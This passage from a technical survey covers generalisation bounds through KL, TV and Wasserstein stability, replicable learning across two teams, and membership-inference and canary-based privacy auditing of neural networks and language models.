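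If they are independent, the formula also sharpens Xu and Raginsky's bound. Lautum information is never negative, so I(S;W) is at most β times the gap. Substituting this into gap ≤ √(2σ²I(S;W)/n) and solving for the gap gives

expected gap ≤ 2σ²β/n

For a loss between 0 and 1, this bound is β/(2n), almost the same as the TV limit when β/n is small. The bound halves if the lautum information is at least as large as the mutual information, which is true when the output is a function of the data plus normal noise.

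### Why KL matches this learner

The logarithm of a Gibbs density is a multiple of the training loss, plus terms that cancel in the average. KL is an average difference of log-densities, so here it reduces to the average difference of losses that the gap measures. TV uses absolute differences of the densities themselves, and Wasserstein distance depends on how far apart the models are, so neither reduces to the loss in this way.

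Aminian and colleagues work out the gap for estimating the mean of a normal distribution with squared loss and a normal prior. The table extends this problem to the average replace-one distances, using 100 one-dimensional training examples and a variance of 1 for both the data and the prior.

| β | Average KL | Average TV | Average W₁ | Exact gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.00013 | 0.005 | 0.0075 | 0.0133 |
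| 100 | 0.020 | 0.063 | 0.0112 | 0.0199 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.0113 | 0.0200 |
| 1,000,000 | 200 | 0.94 | 0.0113 | 0.0200 |

As β grows, the posterior narrows around a single estimate. KL grows without limit and TV approaches 1, while the gap levels off at 0.02. The exact formula still works because it divides KL by β. W₁ also levels off, but the squared loss is not Lipschitz on the whole line, so W₁ does not bound the gap without a further assumption.

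Even where the usual KL bound applies, it can be much larger than the exact gap given by the equation, because it takes the square root of the KL. With n = 10,000, β = 1,000 and an average KL of 0.0001, the gap is 0.001 and the bound √(KL/2) is about 0.007.

The equation covers only the loss in the exponent. If the sampler uses cross-entropy and we care about the error rate, we have to use √(KL/2) or TV instead. The equation also applies only to exact Gibbs posteriors. Rounding the sampled weights cannot increase KL, but the rounded model no longer comes from a Gibbs posterior, so Aminian and colleagues caution that we cannot conclude its gap is smaller.

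Wang and colleagues checked the equivalence in two simulations. In one, the sampler adds Laplace noise to the mean of 100 normal draws cut off at −2 and 2, and the comparison replaces all 100 draws at once. With noise of scale 1, the privacy parameter is ε = 4, because the mean could move from −2 to 2. But two random samples have means so close that the average KL is about 0.007. The other simulation, a one-variable linear regression, also gave an average KL orders of magnitude below the privacy parameter. In both, the rescaled average KL matched the measured gap.

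Wang and colleagues also state that average KL adds up when a second algorithm sees the output of the first. This is too strong as stated, as shown by the mechanism that reports whether the data contain a given rare record. Their proof takes the worst first output separately for each pair of datasets, but their condition limits only the average for each first output fixed in advance.

### Variational inference

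Sampling exactly from the posterior of a neural network is impractical. *Variational inference* approximates the posterior with a simple distribution Q, usually a normal distribution with a separate mean and standard deviation for every weight. SGD adjusts the means and standard deviations to minimise the average training loss plus KL(Q‖π)/n. The log-density of Q is not a multiple of the training loss, so the exact gap formula no longer holds, and KL only gives an upper bound on the gap.

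The step-by-step KL sum for SGLD doesn't work here either, because the algorithm adds no noise to the means and standard deviations, which carry the differences between the two runs from one step to the next. Wei and Khardon, in *Stability-based Generalization Bounds for Variational Inference*, therefore give both runs the same random choices and compare the two final normal distributions. We write Δm for the change in the vector of means, Δs for the change in the vector of standard deviations, and σ₀ for the smallest standard deviation allowed.

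| | KL bound | Wasserstein bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assumption about the loss | Absolute value at most C | L-Lipschitz in the weights |
| Bound on the expected gap | (2C/√σ₀) √E[‖Δs‖₁] + (C/σ₀)(E[‖Δs‖₂] + E[‖Δm‖₂]) | L(E[‖Δm‖₂] + E[‖Δs‖₂]) |
| Loss in the experiments | Error rate, with C = 1 | Log loss, with L left out |

Here ‖Δs‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes, and ‖·‖₂ is ordinary length. Suppose σ₀ is 0.01, the means move by a total distance of 0.001, and 100 standard deviations change by 0.00001 each. The KL bound is then 0.74 and the Wasserstein bound is 0.0011 × L, which is smaller unless L exceeds about 670.

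Most of the 0.74 comes from the square-root term, which is an artefact of the proof. The KL divergence between two normal distributions contains a logarithm of the ratio of standard deviations and a ratio of variances. The proof bounds these separately, although their first-order parts cancel for small changes. If all the standard deviations are close to 0.01, the actual KL is about 0.005, and the same TV argument then gives 0.10. In that case, the Wasserstein bound is smaller only if L is below about 90.

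To estimate Δm and Δs, Wei and Khardon take the difference between the gradients on the old and the new example at each training step, multiply it by a factor for how much later steps can magnify it, add up the results and divide by n. They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a convolutional network, batches of 1,000 and σ₀ = 0.01, averaging over 50 pairs of examples and 10 runs. They used four settings, training with or without randomly cropped and flipped images, and with all labels correct or half of them random.

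The KL bound was below 1 in three of the four settings. It exceeded 1 for half-random labels without cropping and flipping, where the network overfitted badly. The bound also ranked the four settings correctly by the gap between training and test error. The gap was smallest with cropping, flipping and half-random labels, even though the model was poor, because the training error settled at about 50 per cent and the test error was only slightly higher.

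Direct loss minimisation is a variant of variational inference that averages the predicted probabilities before taking the logarithm. It had a larger gap in log loss than standard variational inference, and its Wasserstein bound was also larger.

Wei and Khardon also computed PAC-Bayes bounds, which depend on the KL divergence between the output distribution and a distribution fixed before seeing the data. These bounds were looser in all four settings, did not reflect the benefit of cropping and flipping, and were nearly identical for the two training methods. An extreme case shows how this can happen. Suppose a logistic regression has only two possible examples, (x = 1, y = 1) and (x = −1, y = 0). Both have the same gradient, so replacing one with the other changes nothing and the stability bound is 0. Training still pushes the mean towards infinity, and the PAC-Bayes bound grows with it.

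The plotted stability bounds are estimates, not guarantees. The theorem covers plain SGD, but the experiments used momentum of 0.99. It also requires the largest possible value of the magnification factors, which the experiments estimated from ten trial runs with a margin of four standard deviations.

### Sensitivity from one set of samples

Computing TV, KL or W₁ between two posteriors normally takes samples from both. Odnoblyudova, Dellaporta and Briol (2026), in *A computationally-tractable measure of global sensitivity for sampling-based Bayesian inference*, avoid this with the *Fisher divergence*,

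F(P‖Q) = E_P[‖∇ ln P(w) − ∇ ln Q(w)‖²]

Estimating F requires samples only from P, along with the gradients of both log-densities. The unknown constants Z_S do not depend on w, so they drop out of the gradients. The researchers use F to measure how much a posterior depends on the prior, the loss or β. They do not use it to measure the effect of replacing a training example, but the definition allows this. For two neighbouring datasets, F is (β/n)² times the average squared difference between the loss gradients on the old and the new example.

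Bounding the gap with F requires assumptions about the posterior's shape. If −ln Q curves upwards by at least c in every direction, KL(P‖Q) is at most F/(2c). In the normal-mean example, KL(P‖Q) equals F/(2c). To bound TV and W₁, Odnoblyudova and colleagues assume such curvature only far from the centre, along with upper and lower limits on the density near the centre. Student-t and Laplace distributions fail even this weaker condition, and there is generally no reason to expect the posteriors of deep networks to meet it.

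The calculation takes very little compute. For a model of interacting binary variables on a 6 × 6 grid, drawing 5,000 posterior samples took about 7 seconds, and measuring the sensitivity to β took about 0.0001 seconds more. By contrast, the error of the usual sample estimate of Wasserstein distance shrinks only as m^(−1/d) for m samples in d dimensions, so with 100 weights, halving the error would take 2¹⁰⁰ times as many samples. A KL estimate based on fitted densities did not converge in 25 or 100 dimensions with up to 5,000 samples.

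A sensitive posterior can still give stable predictions. In a model of 62 years of June temperatures at Kilpisjärvi in Finland, the researchers searched for the prior that changed the posterior most, as measured by F. That prior gave almost the same predictions as the original. The Fisher divergence also depends on the model's parametrisation, as W₁ does, whereas TV and KL do not.

### Between TV and stronger measures

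Momeni Hamaneh, Mojahedian and Yassaee (2026), in *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued Lₚ Correlation V_α*, replace KL with a measure that has an adjustable order r (their α). With p(w) for the average of p_S(w) over datasets,

V_r = E_w[(E_S |p_S(w)/p(w) − 1|^r)^(1/r)]

where w comes from p. At r = 1 this is twice the TV distance between the joint distribution of data and model and the distribution they would have if independent. Larger values of r give more weight to datasets that make a model much more likely than usual.

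The bound on the gap is V_r times a measure of how far a fixed model's training loss deviates from its expected loss. At r = 1, the measure is the largest deviation over all datasets, which often does not shrink as n grows. At r = 2, it is the standard deviation, which falls as 1/√n. When r is above 2, the bound can apply even if the loss has infinite variance. With r = 3, for example, only the average of |loss − mean|^1.5 has to be finite, and the measure falls as n^(−1/3).

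For a Gibbs posterior and a loss between 0 and 1, the explicit bound from Momeni Hamaneh and colleagues at r = 2 is e^(2β)(e^(2β/n) − 1)/(2√2). With 10,000 examples, it is 0.0005 at β = 1 but 7.8 at β = 5, where β/(2n) is 0.00025. They acknowledge that the bound is exponentially loose when β grows with n, but it is already useless at values of β far too small to fit most data.

They also estimated bounds from the losses of trained networks, using a small network on two MNIST digits and a pretrained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. For the error rate, five of the six versions came close to the measured gap, and the sixth was about twice the gap. For cross-entropy on MNIST, that sixth version was up to 28 times the gap and one other was up to 17 times. These estimates are not guarantees, and they need repeated training runs and held-out labelled examples. In this set-up they also do not depend on r,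 so they cannot show whether one order is better than another. In simulations of Bayesian linear regression, where the densities have a closed form, tuning r did tighten the bounds substantially.

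## Two teams training on separate samples

Suppose two research teams run the same learning algorithm, each on its own sample of n examples from the same population D. Their datasets may have no examples in common, so low sensitivity to replacing one example guarantees little about how similar their output distributions are. For example, if a learner trains on 100 examples chosen at random from a dataset of 10,000, replacing one example in the dataset changes its output distribution by at most 0.01 in TV distance. But if the two teams' datasets share no examples, the TV distance between their output distributions can be 1.

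Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Indistinguishability of Learning Algorithms*, call an algorithm *TV-indistinguishable* with parameter ρ if, for every D and two independent samples S and S′ from it,

E[TV(A(S), A(S′))] ≤ ρ

A stricter condition comes from Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility in Learning*, who wanted a second team to be able to check a published result on its own data. An algorithm is *replicable* with parameter ρ if two teams that share their random bits r obtain exactly the same model with probability at least 1 − ρ:

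P(A(S; r) ≠ A(S′; r)) ≤ ρ

The model then depends almost entirely on r. If ρ is 0.01, then for at least 90 per cent of the possible values of r, at least 90 per cent of samples lead to the same model. Impagliazzo and colleagues point out that replicability is also easy to test on a given population, by running the algorithm on many pairs of samples and counting how often the two models match.

### Rounding an average to a shared grid

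If each example is a measurement with standard deviation 0.5 and n is 10,000, the expected gap between the two teams' averages is 0.0056. To get identical answers, the teams divide the number line into cells of width 0.1 and shift the whole grid by a shared random amount. Each team reports the midpoint of the cell that contains its average. Two averages a small distance d apart fall in different cells with probability d/0.1, so the teams disagree 5.6 per cent of the time. The rounding error is at most 0.05.

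The random shift is essential because, with a fixed grid, the teams would disagree half the time if the true mean lay on a boundary, no matter how much data they had.

Over all possible shifts, the reported midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere within 0.05 of the average. Adding uniform noise between −0.05 and 0.05 to the average therefore gives exactly the same output distribution, but two teams that add the same noise value to different averages still get different results. Kalavasis and colleagues stress that replicability depends on how an algorithm uses its random bits, while TV indistinguishability depends only on its output distributions.

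| What each team reports | Average TV | Average KL | Average W₁ | Chance of identical results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact average | 1 | infinite | 0.0056 | 0 |
| Average plus shared uniform noise | 0.056 | infinite | 0.0056 | 0 |
| Average rounded to a shared grid | 0.056 | infinite | 0.0056 | 94% |
| Average plus normal noise of standard deviation 0.029 | 0.078 | 0.03 | 0.0056 | at least 85%, with the method below |

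For cells of width w, the chance of disagreement is about 1/(w√(πn)), so lowering it to ρ takes about 1/(πw²ρ²) examples. With w = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, that is about 318,000 examples. Impagliazzo and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this growth. Estimating a proportion to within τ takes on the order of 1/τ² examples, and doing so replicably takes on the order of 1/(τ²ρ²).

### From close distributions to identical models

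Running the algorithm on S and S′ with the same random bits couples A(S) and A(S′). The TV distance between them is the smallest probability of a mismatch over all couplings, so an algorithm that is replicable with parameter ρ is also TV-indistinguishable with parameter ρ.

The converse is harder, because the best coupling depends on both samples and neither team sees the other's. Kalavasis and colleagues solve this with a sampling method by Angel and Spinka. The shared bits generate an infinite list of candidates. Each candidate pairs a model h, drawn from a fixed reference distribution, with a random height y. Each team computes the density of its own output distribution relative to the reference and returns the first h whose y lies below the density at h.

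The area under each team's density curve is 1, the area under both curves is 1 − TV, and the area under at least one is 1 + TV. If the first candidate that lies under at least one curve lies under both, both teams return it. This happens with probability (1 − TV)/(1 + TV), so the probability of a mismatch is at most 2TV/(1 + TV). This bound is concave in TV, so averaging over samples shows that the new algorithm is replicable with parameter 2ρ/(1 + ρ), or 0.18 for ρ = 0.1. It has the same output distribution as the original on every dataset, and so the same errors.

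No general method can improve on this formula. Suppose that, depending on its data, a team must choose with equal probability between models a and b, between b and c, or between a and c. Any two of these distributions are at TV distance ½. Once the shared bits are fixed, each case has one answer. At most one of the three pairs of answers can match, because two matches would make all three answers the same, and no model is an option in all three cases. The mismatch probability, averaged over the three pairs, is therefore at least 2/3, which is what the formula gives for a TV distance of ½.

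The proof requires a reference distribution that gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under some A(S). If the set of possible inputs is countable, mixing the distributions A(S) for all datasets S of size n, with weights ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, gives such a reference. Kalavasis and colleagues leave open whether the equivalence holds on every uncountable domain. The method can also be extremely slow, since with N possible models and a uniform reference, a team goes through N candidates on average before accepting one.

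### What indistinguishability implies for the generalisation gap

If an algorithm is TV-indistinguishable with parameter ρ, then A(S) is on average within TV distance ρ of P_W, the average of A(S) over samples. As before, this distance limits the expected gap, which is therefore at most ρ for a loss between 0 and 1.

Kalavasis and colleagues prove a bound for individual samples. With probability at least 1 − δ − 4√ρ over S, the gap averaged over models drawn from A(S) is at most

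√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) + √ρ

The square roots come from Markov's inequality, which implies that if the average distance is small, the distance is small for most samples. With n = 10,000, δ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.0001, the gap is at most 0.026 with probability at least 0.95. With ρ = 0.01, the bound on the gap rises to 0.116 and the guaranteed probability falls to 0.59, and above ρ = 1/16 the theorem gives no guarantee.

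The bound doesn't cover single runs. For example, the occasional memoriser is TV-indistinguishable with parameter 0.01, even though it returns a lookup table in one run out of a hundred.

### Two families of equivalent notions

*The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (Moran, Schefler and Shafer, 2023) compares many notions of stability by which classes of problems they allow an algorithm to learn. A class is a set of yes/no rules, and learning it means reaching a small error on new data whenever some rule in the class labels all the data correctly. Two notions are *weakly equivalent* if every class that has a learner satisfying one also has a learner satisfying the other. The two learners can be different algorithms, and one may need far more data.

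Most of these notions compare A(S) with a distribution that doesn't depend on the sample. They fall into two families, based on whether that distribution may depend on D.

| | May depend on D | The same for every D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equivalent notions | Approximate differential privacy, KL, mutual information; also TV indistinguishability and replicability if the inputs are countable | Pure differential privacy, KL, Rényi divergence |
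| Classes with a stable learner | Finite Littlestone dimension | Finite fractional clique dimension |

For replicability and approximate privacy, Kalavasis and colleagues prove the equivalence without the countability condition. In both families, KL may grow with n as long as it grows more slowly than n, because the corresponding bounds on the gap divide KL by n. The fractional clique dimension is finite if, for some m, there is one fixed distribution over rules such that a rule drawn from it fits any possible sample of m examples with probability above 2⁻ᵐ, the chance of guessing all m labels by tossing coins.

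We can infer little about a particular algorithm from weak equivalence, as a learner from the second family shows. It draws rules from a fixed prior until one fits all the training data. If the fitting rules have total prior probability p, the KL divergence of the output distribution from the prior is ln(1/p). Moran and colleagues prove that for every class with a purely private learner, some prior keeps this divergence to order ln n. But the learner isn't purely private. Replacing one example can eliminate a rule that fitted before, so the KL divergence between the output distributions on neighbouring datasets can be infinite. A private learner for the same class has to be a different algorithm, such as a Gibbs posterior with a suitable β.

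The numbers can also be very far apart. Moran and colleagues cite a theorem by Pradeep, Nachum and Gastpar that any class with Littlestone dimension d has a learner whose output shares at most about 2ᵈ bits of mutual information with its training data. For d = 10, Xu and Raginsky's bound on this learner's generalization gap falls to 0.05 at about 143,000 examples. For d = 20, reaching 0.05 takes 145 million examples.

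TV-stability for neighbouring datasets belongs to neither family. Kalavasis and colleagues point out that training on a small random subset achieves it for every learnable class.

### Littlestone dimension and thresholds

Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner in a guessing game. The opponent names inputs one at a time, and the learner guesses each label. The opponent can declare a guess wrong as long as some rule in the class still fits all the answers.

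For rules that label exactly one number positive, the dimension is 1. The learner guesses "negative" until its first mistake, which reveals the positive number. This class also has a simple replicable learner. The teams draw a shared random cutoff between 0.05 and 0.1. Each team returns the rule for the positive number if the share of positive examples in its sample exceeds the cutoff, and the rule "always negative" otherwise. With 10,000 examples per team and a true share of 0.07, the cutoff falls between the two teams' estimates about 6 per cent of the time, and they then return different rules.

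A threshold rule labels a number positive if it exceeds some value a. Ordinary learning is easy because any threshold between the largest negative and the smallest positive example works well. But in the game on the real line, the opponent can keep naming numbers inside the interval where a might still lie, without end. The Littlestone dimension is therefore infinite, so no algorithm can learn thresholds replicably for every D from a fixed number of examples.

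The shared grid fails because no cell width suits every population. Cells of width 0.1 are useless if all the data lie within 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of each other. If the teams estimated a width from their data, their estimates would differ slightly and need rounding too.

On a computer with 64-bit numbers, the dimension is only 64, so a replicable learner exists. Impagliazzo and colleagues give a replicable method for finding approximate medians, which can also be used to learn thresholds replicably. The sample size it needs includes a factor of (3/τ²) to the power log*|X|, where τ is the accuracy, |X| is the number of possible inputs, and log*|X| is how many times one must take the logarithm of |X| to reach 1 or less. For 64-bit numbers log*|X| is 5, and with τ = 0.1 the factor is about 2 × 10¹².

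### The cost of converting between notions

For problems with finitely many possible outputs, Bun, Gaboardi and colleagues (2023), in *Stability is Stable*, give explicit conversions between approximate privacy and replicability that need at most roughly the square of the original number of examples. One intermediate notion is *perfect generalisation*, which requires that, for most samples, the probabilities of all outputs are within a factor e^ε, plus a slack δ, of those under a distribution that depends only on D. *Differential privacy from axioms* (2025) adds a route that starts from TV. If the average TV between two teams is ρ, at most a fraction √ρ of sample pairs have a TV of √ρ or more. This gives perfect generalisation with ε = 0, which can be converted to replicability and then to privacy.

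Replicability requires much more data when teams need many answers. Suppose each of the 10,000 records holds 100 independent measurements, and the teams round the 100 averages on separate grids. All 100 results then match only 0.3 per cent of the time. The teams would have to disagree on each average 100 times less often to bring the overall chance of disagreement back to about 5.6 per cent, and that takes 10,000 times as much data.

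If one problem takes n examples, this approach takes about nk² for k problems, and going through differential privacy takes about n²k. Banihashem, Bateni and colleagues (2026), in *Replicable Composition*, reduce this to about nk, up to logarithmic factors. For n = 1,000 and k = 100, the three approaches take about 10 million, 100 million and 100,000 examples, ignoring those factors. The new method converts each algorithm to a perfectly generalising one, combines these, and converts the result back using shared random bits. The ε parameters combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, much as in the KL analysis of noisy answers. For TV-indistinguishable algorithms in general, the researchers know of no better rule than adding the distances.

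Treating the 100 averages jointly makes disagreement less frequent. With a million records, rounding each average on its own grid gives at least one mismatch 43 per cent of the time. If the teams instead add normal noise to every average, with a standard deviation of 0.029 to match the typical rounding error, the TV distance between their full lists of results is about 0.10. Using the shared list of candidates, they then disagree at most 18 per cent of the time.

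Banihashem and colleagues prove that nk² examples are necessary if each problem depends on the answers to earlier ones. Each algorithm must then answer before anyone knows the next problem, so the mismatches are independent and accumulate. Differential privacy has no such penalty for adaptive problems.

Replicable learning can need more examples than ordinary learning even for a single problem. For a finite class H, ordinary learning to error ε takes about (log|H|)/ε examples. *The Sample Complexity of Replicable Realizable PAC Learning* (Larsen, Mathiasen and colleagues, 2026) constructs classes for which replicable learning takes about (log|H|)^(3/2)/ε. With its random bits fixed, a learner often can't distinguish two nearly identical rules from a small sample, so it usually returns the same model for both. Linking many such pairs shows that some very different rules must share a model,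 which can't be accurate for all of them. The theorem is a result about growth rates, since it applies only to classes with a VC dimension of at least 10¹¹.

### Computing time

Bun and colleagues also show that some problems are easy to solve privately but infeasible to solve replicably, if certain public-key encryption schemes are secure. For example, suppose every training example is an encryption of the same secret bit, and the task is to output any encryption of that bit. A private learner can re-encrypt a randomly chosen example, with a small chance of encrypting a random bit instead. A replicable learner with fixed randomness would usually return one particular encryption for 0 and a different one for 1. An attacker could run it on re-encrypted copies of an intercepted message and learn the bit by checking which of the two it returns.

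In the other direction, Noivirt, Sorrell and Tsfadia (2026) report in *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* that every efficient replicable algorithm gives an efficient private one. They also present the first efficient replicable learner for parities on arbitrary populations. A parity rule outputs whether an input has an odd number of 1s in some unknown set of positions.

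The usual method for learning parities, solving linear equations, isn't replicable if some examples are rare. If one example in n, on average, points in a direction that the others don't cover, a sample of size n misses that direction about 37 per cent of the time, and the two teams cover the same directions only 53 per cent of the time. Noivirt and colleagues instead split each sample into many small groups, count how many groups span each subspace, and keep the subspaces whose count exceeds a shared random cutoff.

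### Agreeing on predictions instead of models

*Approximate Replicability in Learning* (Hopkins, Impagliazzo and Ye, 2025) avoids the impossibility result for thresholds by relaxing the requirement in three ways. *Pointwise replicability* requires the teams' models to agree, with high probability, on any one input fixed in advance. *Approximate replicability* requires them to agree on most inputs from the population. *Semi-replicability* still requires identical models, but lets the teams share a pool of unlabelled examples as well as random bits.

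Every class with finite VC dimension d is learnable under all three, at least if the set of inputs is countable. For a fixed level of replicability and an error within α of the best rule, the first two need about d/α² + 1/α⁴ examples, up to logarithmic factors. Semi-replicability needs about d²/α² labelled examples and d/α shared ones. For thresholds, the shared examples provide the missing scale, because the teams only have to choose among the gaps between those examples.

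Approximate replicability corresponds to a small Wasserstein distance when the distance between two classifiers is measured as the fraction of new inputs on which they disagree. If the teams' models disagree on more than a fraction γ of inputs with probability below ρ, the average W₁ between their output distributions is at most γ + ρ. A small W₁ alone doesn't limit the generalisation gap. If inputs never repeat, two teams' lookup tables agree on every new input, but each has a gap of 1. The loss on a training example is not Lipschitz in this distance, because two classifiers can differ on that example and agree almost everywhere else. Hopkins and colleagues therefore require their learners to be both accurate on new data and consistent between teams.

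## Estimating the sensitivity of a trained neural network

For most large networks, no theorem gives a useful bound on any of the three distances, so one has to measure sensitivity. For TV, one can use a *membership test* from privacy research, which takes a trained model and an example and predicts whether the model was trained on that example.

*Optimal Membership Inference Bounds for Adaptive Composition of Sampled Gaussian Mechanisms* (Mahloujifar, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2022) describes the test as a game. An attacker picks a dataset and one further example. A fair coin flip determines whether the example is added to the dataset, a challenger trains a model on the result, and the attacker looks at the model and guesses whether the example was included. The attacker's *advantage* is twice the probability of a correct guess, minus 1, so blind guessing scores 0 and always guessing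 correctly scores 1. Since the best strategy fails with probability ½(1 − TV), the largest possible advantage is the TV distance.

Every membership test therefore gives a lower bound on TV, namely its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. A test that recognises 60 per cent of members and wrongly flags 25 per cent of non-members shows that TV is at least 0.35, apart from sampling error. (This is the TV for adding or removing an example. For replacing one, it can be up to twice as large.)

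In practice the tester rarely knows the rest of the training data. Aubinais, Gassiat and Piantanida (2023), in *Fundamental Limits of Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, treat the other examples as random. If the tested example is equally likely to be a training example or a fresh draw, the best possible advantage is the TV distance between the joint distribution of the model and a training example and the distribution they would have if they were independent. This distance is the TV dependence, which Alabdulmohsin proved to be the largest expected generalisation gap of any loss between 0 and 1. The two results agree because a membership test defines such a loss, equal to 1 if the test calls an example a non-member and 0 otherwise. The generalisation gap of this loss is the test's advantage.

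The loss that one cares about can have a much smaller gap between training examples and new ones. Aubinais and colleagues trained a network on a regression task until every training example had a loss below one millionth, while almost no new example did. A threshold at that value identifies the training examples almost perfectly, and would do so even if the losses on new examples were only 0.001.

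A failed test proves much less than a successful one, because a better test might succeed. *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* (Haghifam, Smith and Ullman, 2025) gives an example in which every test fails unless the attacker has a lot of extra data. The "model" is the average of n draws from a normal distribution in many dimensions, plus noise with ρ times the standard deviation of the data. Once there are about n + n²ρ² dimensions, an attacker who knows the population can recognise members of the training set. An attacker who must learn about the population from reference samples also needs about n + n²ρ² samples. With n = 10,000 and ρ = 0.1, that is about a million samples, ignoring constants, or a hundred times the size of the training set. The tests in use need only about n reference samples, and their form prevents them from gaining much from more.

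### Tests on language models

For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. For each test, they trained 128 reference models on random halves of a pool of web text. The test compares the target model's loss on an example with the losses of reference models that trained on that example and those that did not.

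Membership inference studies often report the AUC, which is the probability that a random member of the training set gets a higher score than a random non-member. Random guessing gives 0.5. If TV is t, the true-positive rate exceeds the false-positive rate by at most t, which limits the AUC to ½ + t − t²/2. An AUC of a therefore requires a TV of at least 1 − √(2 − 2a).

| Parameters | Passes over the data | AUC | TV at least |
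| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 million | 1 | 0.592 | 0.10 |
| 85 million | 1 | 0.699 | 0.22 |
| 302 million | 1 | 0.689 | 0.21 |
| 489 million | 1 | 0.547 | 0.05 |
| 604 million | 1 | 0.654 | 0.17 |
| 1,018 million | 1 | 0.553 | 0.05 |
| 140 million | 10 | 0.797 | 0.36 |

Larger models had proportionally more training data here, and the researchers expected the AUC to stay roughly level. They have no firm explanation for the irregular pattern. When they gave every model the same 8.3 million examples, the larger ones were consistently easier to test. For a model with 44 million parameters, repeating data also raised the AUC, from 0.620 with one pass over all the data to 0.744 with two passes over half of it.

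These are averages, and individual examples vary. Examples that the model saw late in training were easier to recognise, and longer examples often were too. Recognising an example as training data doesn't mean that the model can reproduce it. Of the 1,000 examples with the highest scores, 713 were in the training data, but extracting even the most exposed of them with 90 per cent confidence would take about 230,000 attempts.

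Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, looked for high sensitivity instead of typical sensitivity. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, a Google language model, on emails from the energy company Enron mixed with 3,000 *canaries*, texts invented only to test whether they can be detected. They kept another 3,000 canaries out of the data as a control. Their test for whether a canary was in the data measured how much fine-tuning raised the text's probability. The best canaries were emails that a Gemma model wrote at a high sampling temperature, which makes the wording unusual. With ten copies of each in the data, the test perfectly separated the included canaries from the controls. Removing ten copies takes ten single changes, whose TV distances must add up to at least the TV distance for removing all ten. If that distance is 1, the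 average per change is at least 0.1.

In another experiment, each canary appeared only once and the training program added a little noise. Only canaries written by the model reached a level of separation that the researchers equate with 75 per cent true positives at 25 per cent false positives, or a TV of 0.5. Random tokens, real emails and three other kinds of canary fell short, so an auditor who used only those would have missed this sensitivity.

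Mitchell and colleagues also tested the case where a company keeps the model private and publishes only text it generates. They trained a second model on 100,000 emails generated by the first and looked for traces of the canaries in the second model. Generating text is post-processing, so it cannot increase TV. The test did become much weaker, but it still recognised some canaries.

Putting many canaries into one training run saves a lot of computation. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) describes how to get a meaningful lower bound on the privacy parameters from a single run, but *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) warns that such bounds can be looser than those from repeated training. These bounds are very loose for TV. An algorithm that copies its training data in one run out of twenty has a TV of 0.05, but an audit of a run in which it copies the data would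 identify every canary. A perfect score in one run shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that TV is at least about 0.05. A stronger conclusion requires the assumption that other runs would look similar, and the TV values in the table depend on that assumption too. When Hayes and colleagues repeated one of their experiments with 16 random seeds, the true-positive rates varied noticeably, especially for the larger models.

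### Retraining a few times

A more direct approach is to train the network repeatedly on each of two neighbouring datasets and compare the weights, but twenty runs on each are too few to estimate TV. Suppose training can end in any of 10¹² equally likely models. The forty runs will then almost certainly give forty different models, whether the two output distributions are identical (TV = 0) or have no model in common (TV = 1). Repeats become likely only after about a million runs, and a real network has far more than 10¹² possible outcomes.

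KL divergence is even harder to estimate, because very rare outcomes can dominate it. If one training run in a million produces a network that stores a copy of the replaced example, KL divergence can be infinite, and a sample of twenty runs will almost certainly not include such a network.

One could train a classifier to guess which dataset a set of weights came from. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) shows that TV is at least 1 minus twice the classifier's error rate. This bound is below the true TV by twice the gap between the classifier's error rate and the lowest possible error rate. With only forty examples to train the classifier on and millions of weights in each, there is no reason to expect that gap to be small.

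W₁ is easier to bound from above. Hardt, Recht and Singer paired each training run on one dataset with a run on the other that used the same random choices. The average distance between the final weights in such pairs estimates an upper bound on W₁. The fraction of pairs whose final weights differ likewise estimates an upper bound on TV, but it is nearly always 1, so this bound is rarely informative.

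TV and KL are easier to estimate for something simpler than the weights, such as the model's loss on the replaced example. Computing the loss from the weights is post-processing, so it cannot increase either distance. The TV between the two distributions of losses still bounds the generalisation gap, because the replace-one identity depends on the model only through that loss. This bound is therefore at least as tight as the one given by the TV between the weights.

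Estimating the TV between loss distributions still takes many runs. If we sort the losses from 64 runs on each dataset into ten equally likely bins, the estimated TV between two identical distributions will be about 0.21 by chance. Reducing this to 0.02 takes about 6,400 runs on each dataset. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) also reduces each sample to a single score, and derives lower bounds on TV that hold with high probability. These bounds can demonstrate sensitivity, but limiting the gap requires an upper bound on TV. For one known loss, estimating the gap from held-out examples takes much less computation. The TV between loss distributions is more useful for covering many quantities at once, such as error rates at every possible threshold.

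### Conditional mutual information

Conditional mutual information (CMI) turns membership testing into a bound on the gap. It measures how much the model reveals about which example in each of n pairs went into the training set, and is at most n ln 2. By a theorem in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, for a loss between 0 and 1,

|expected gap| ≤ √(2 CMI/n)

With CMI at its maximum, the right-hand side is 1.18. It falls below 1 when CMI is less than half a nat per pair.

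The proof uses the model only through its losses, so CMI can be computed from the losses on each pair instead of from the weights. This cannot increase CMI, because post-processing never does. Suppose a classifier makes no errors on its training data and errs on 5 per cent of new examples. In one pair out of twenty, an error identifies the example left out of the training set, and the other pairs give no information. The information is therefore 0.05 × ln 2 = 0.035 nats per pair, and the bound is 0.26, about five times the true gap. A second bound from the same paper, 3 CMI/n for a training loss of zero, gives 0.10. In this special case, dividing the information per pair by ln 2 gives a still tighter bound of exactly 0.05, which equals the true gap.

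The bounds of Momeni Hamaneh and colleagues and of Peng and colleagues were among the tightest for trained image classifiers. Most of these bounds were close to the measured gap, but both groups' bounds need held-out examples.

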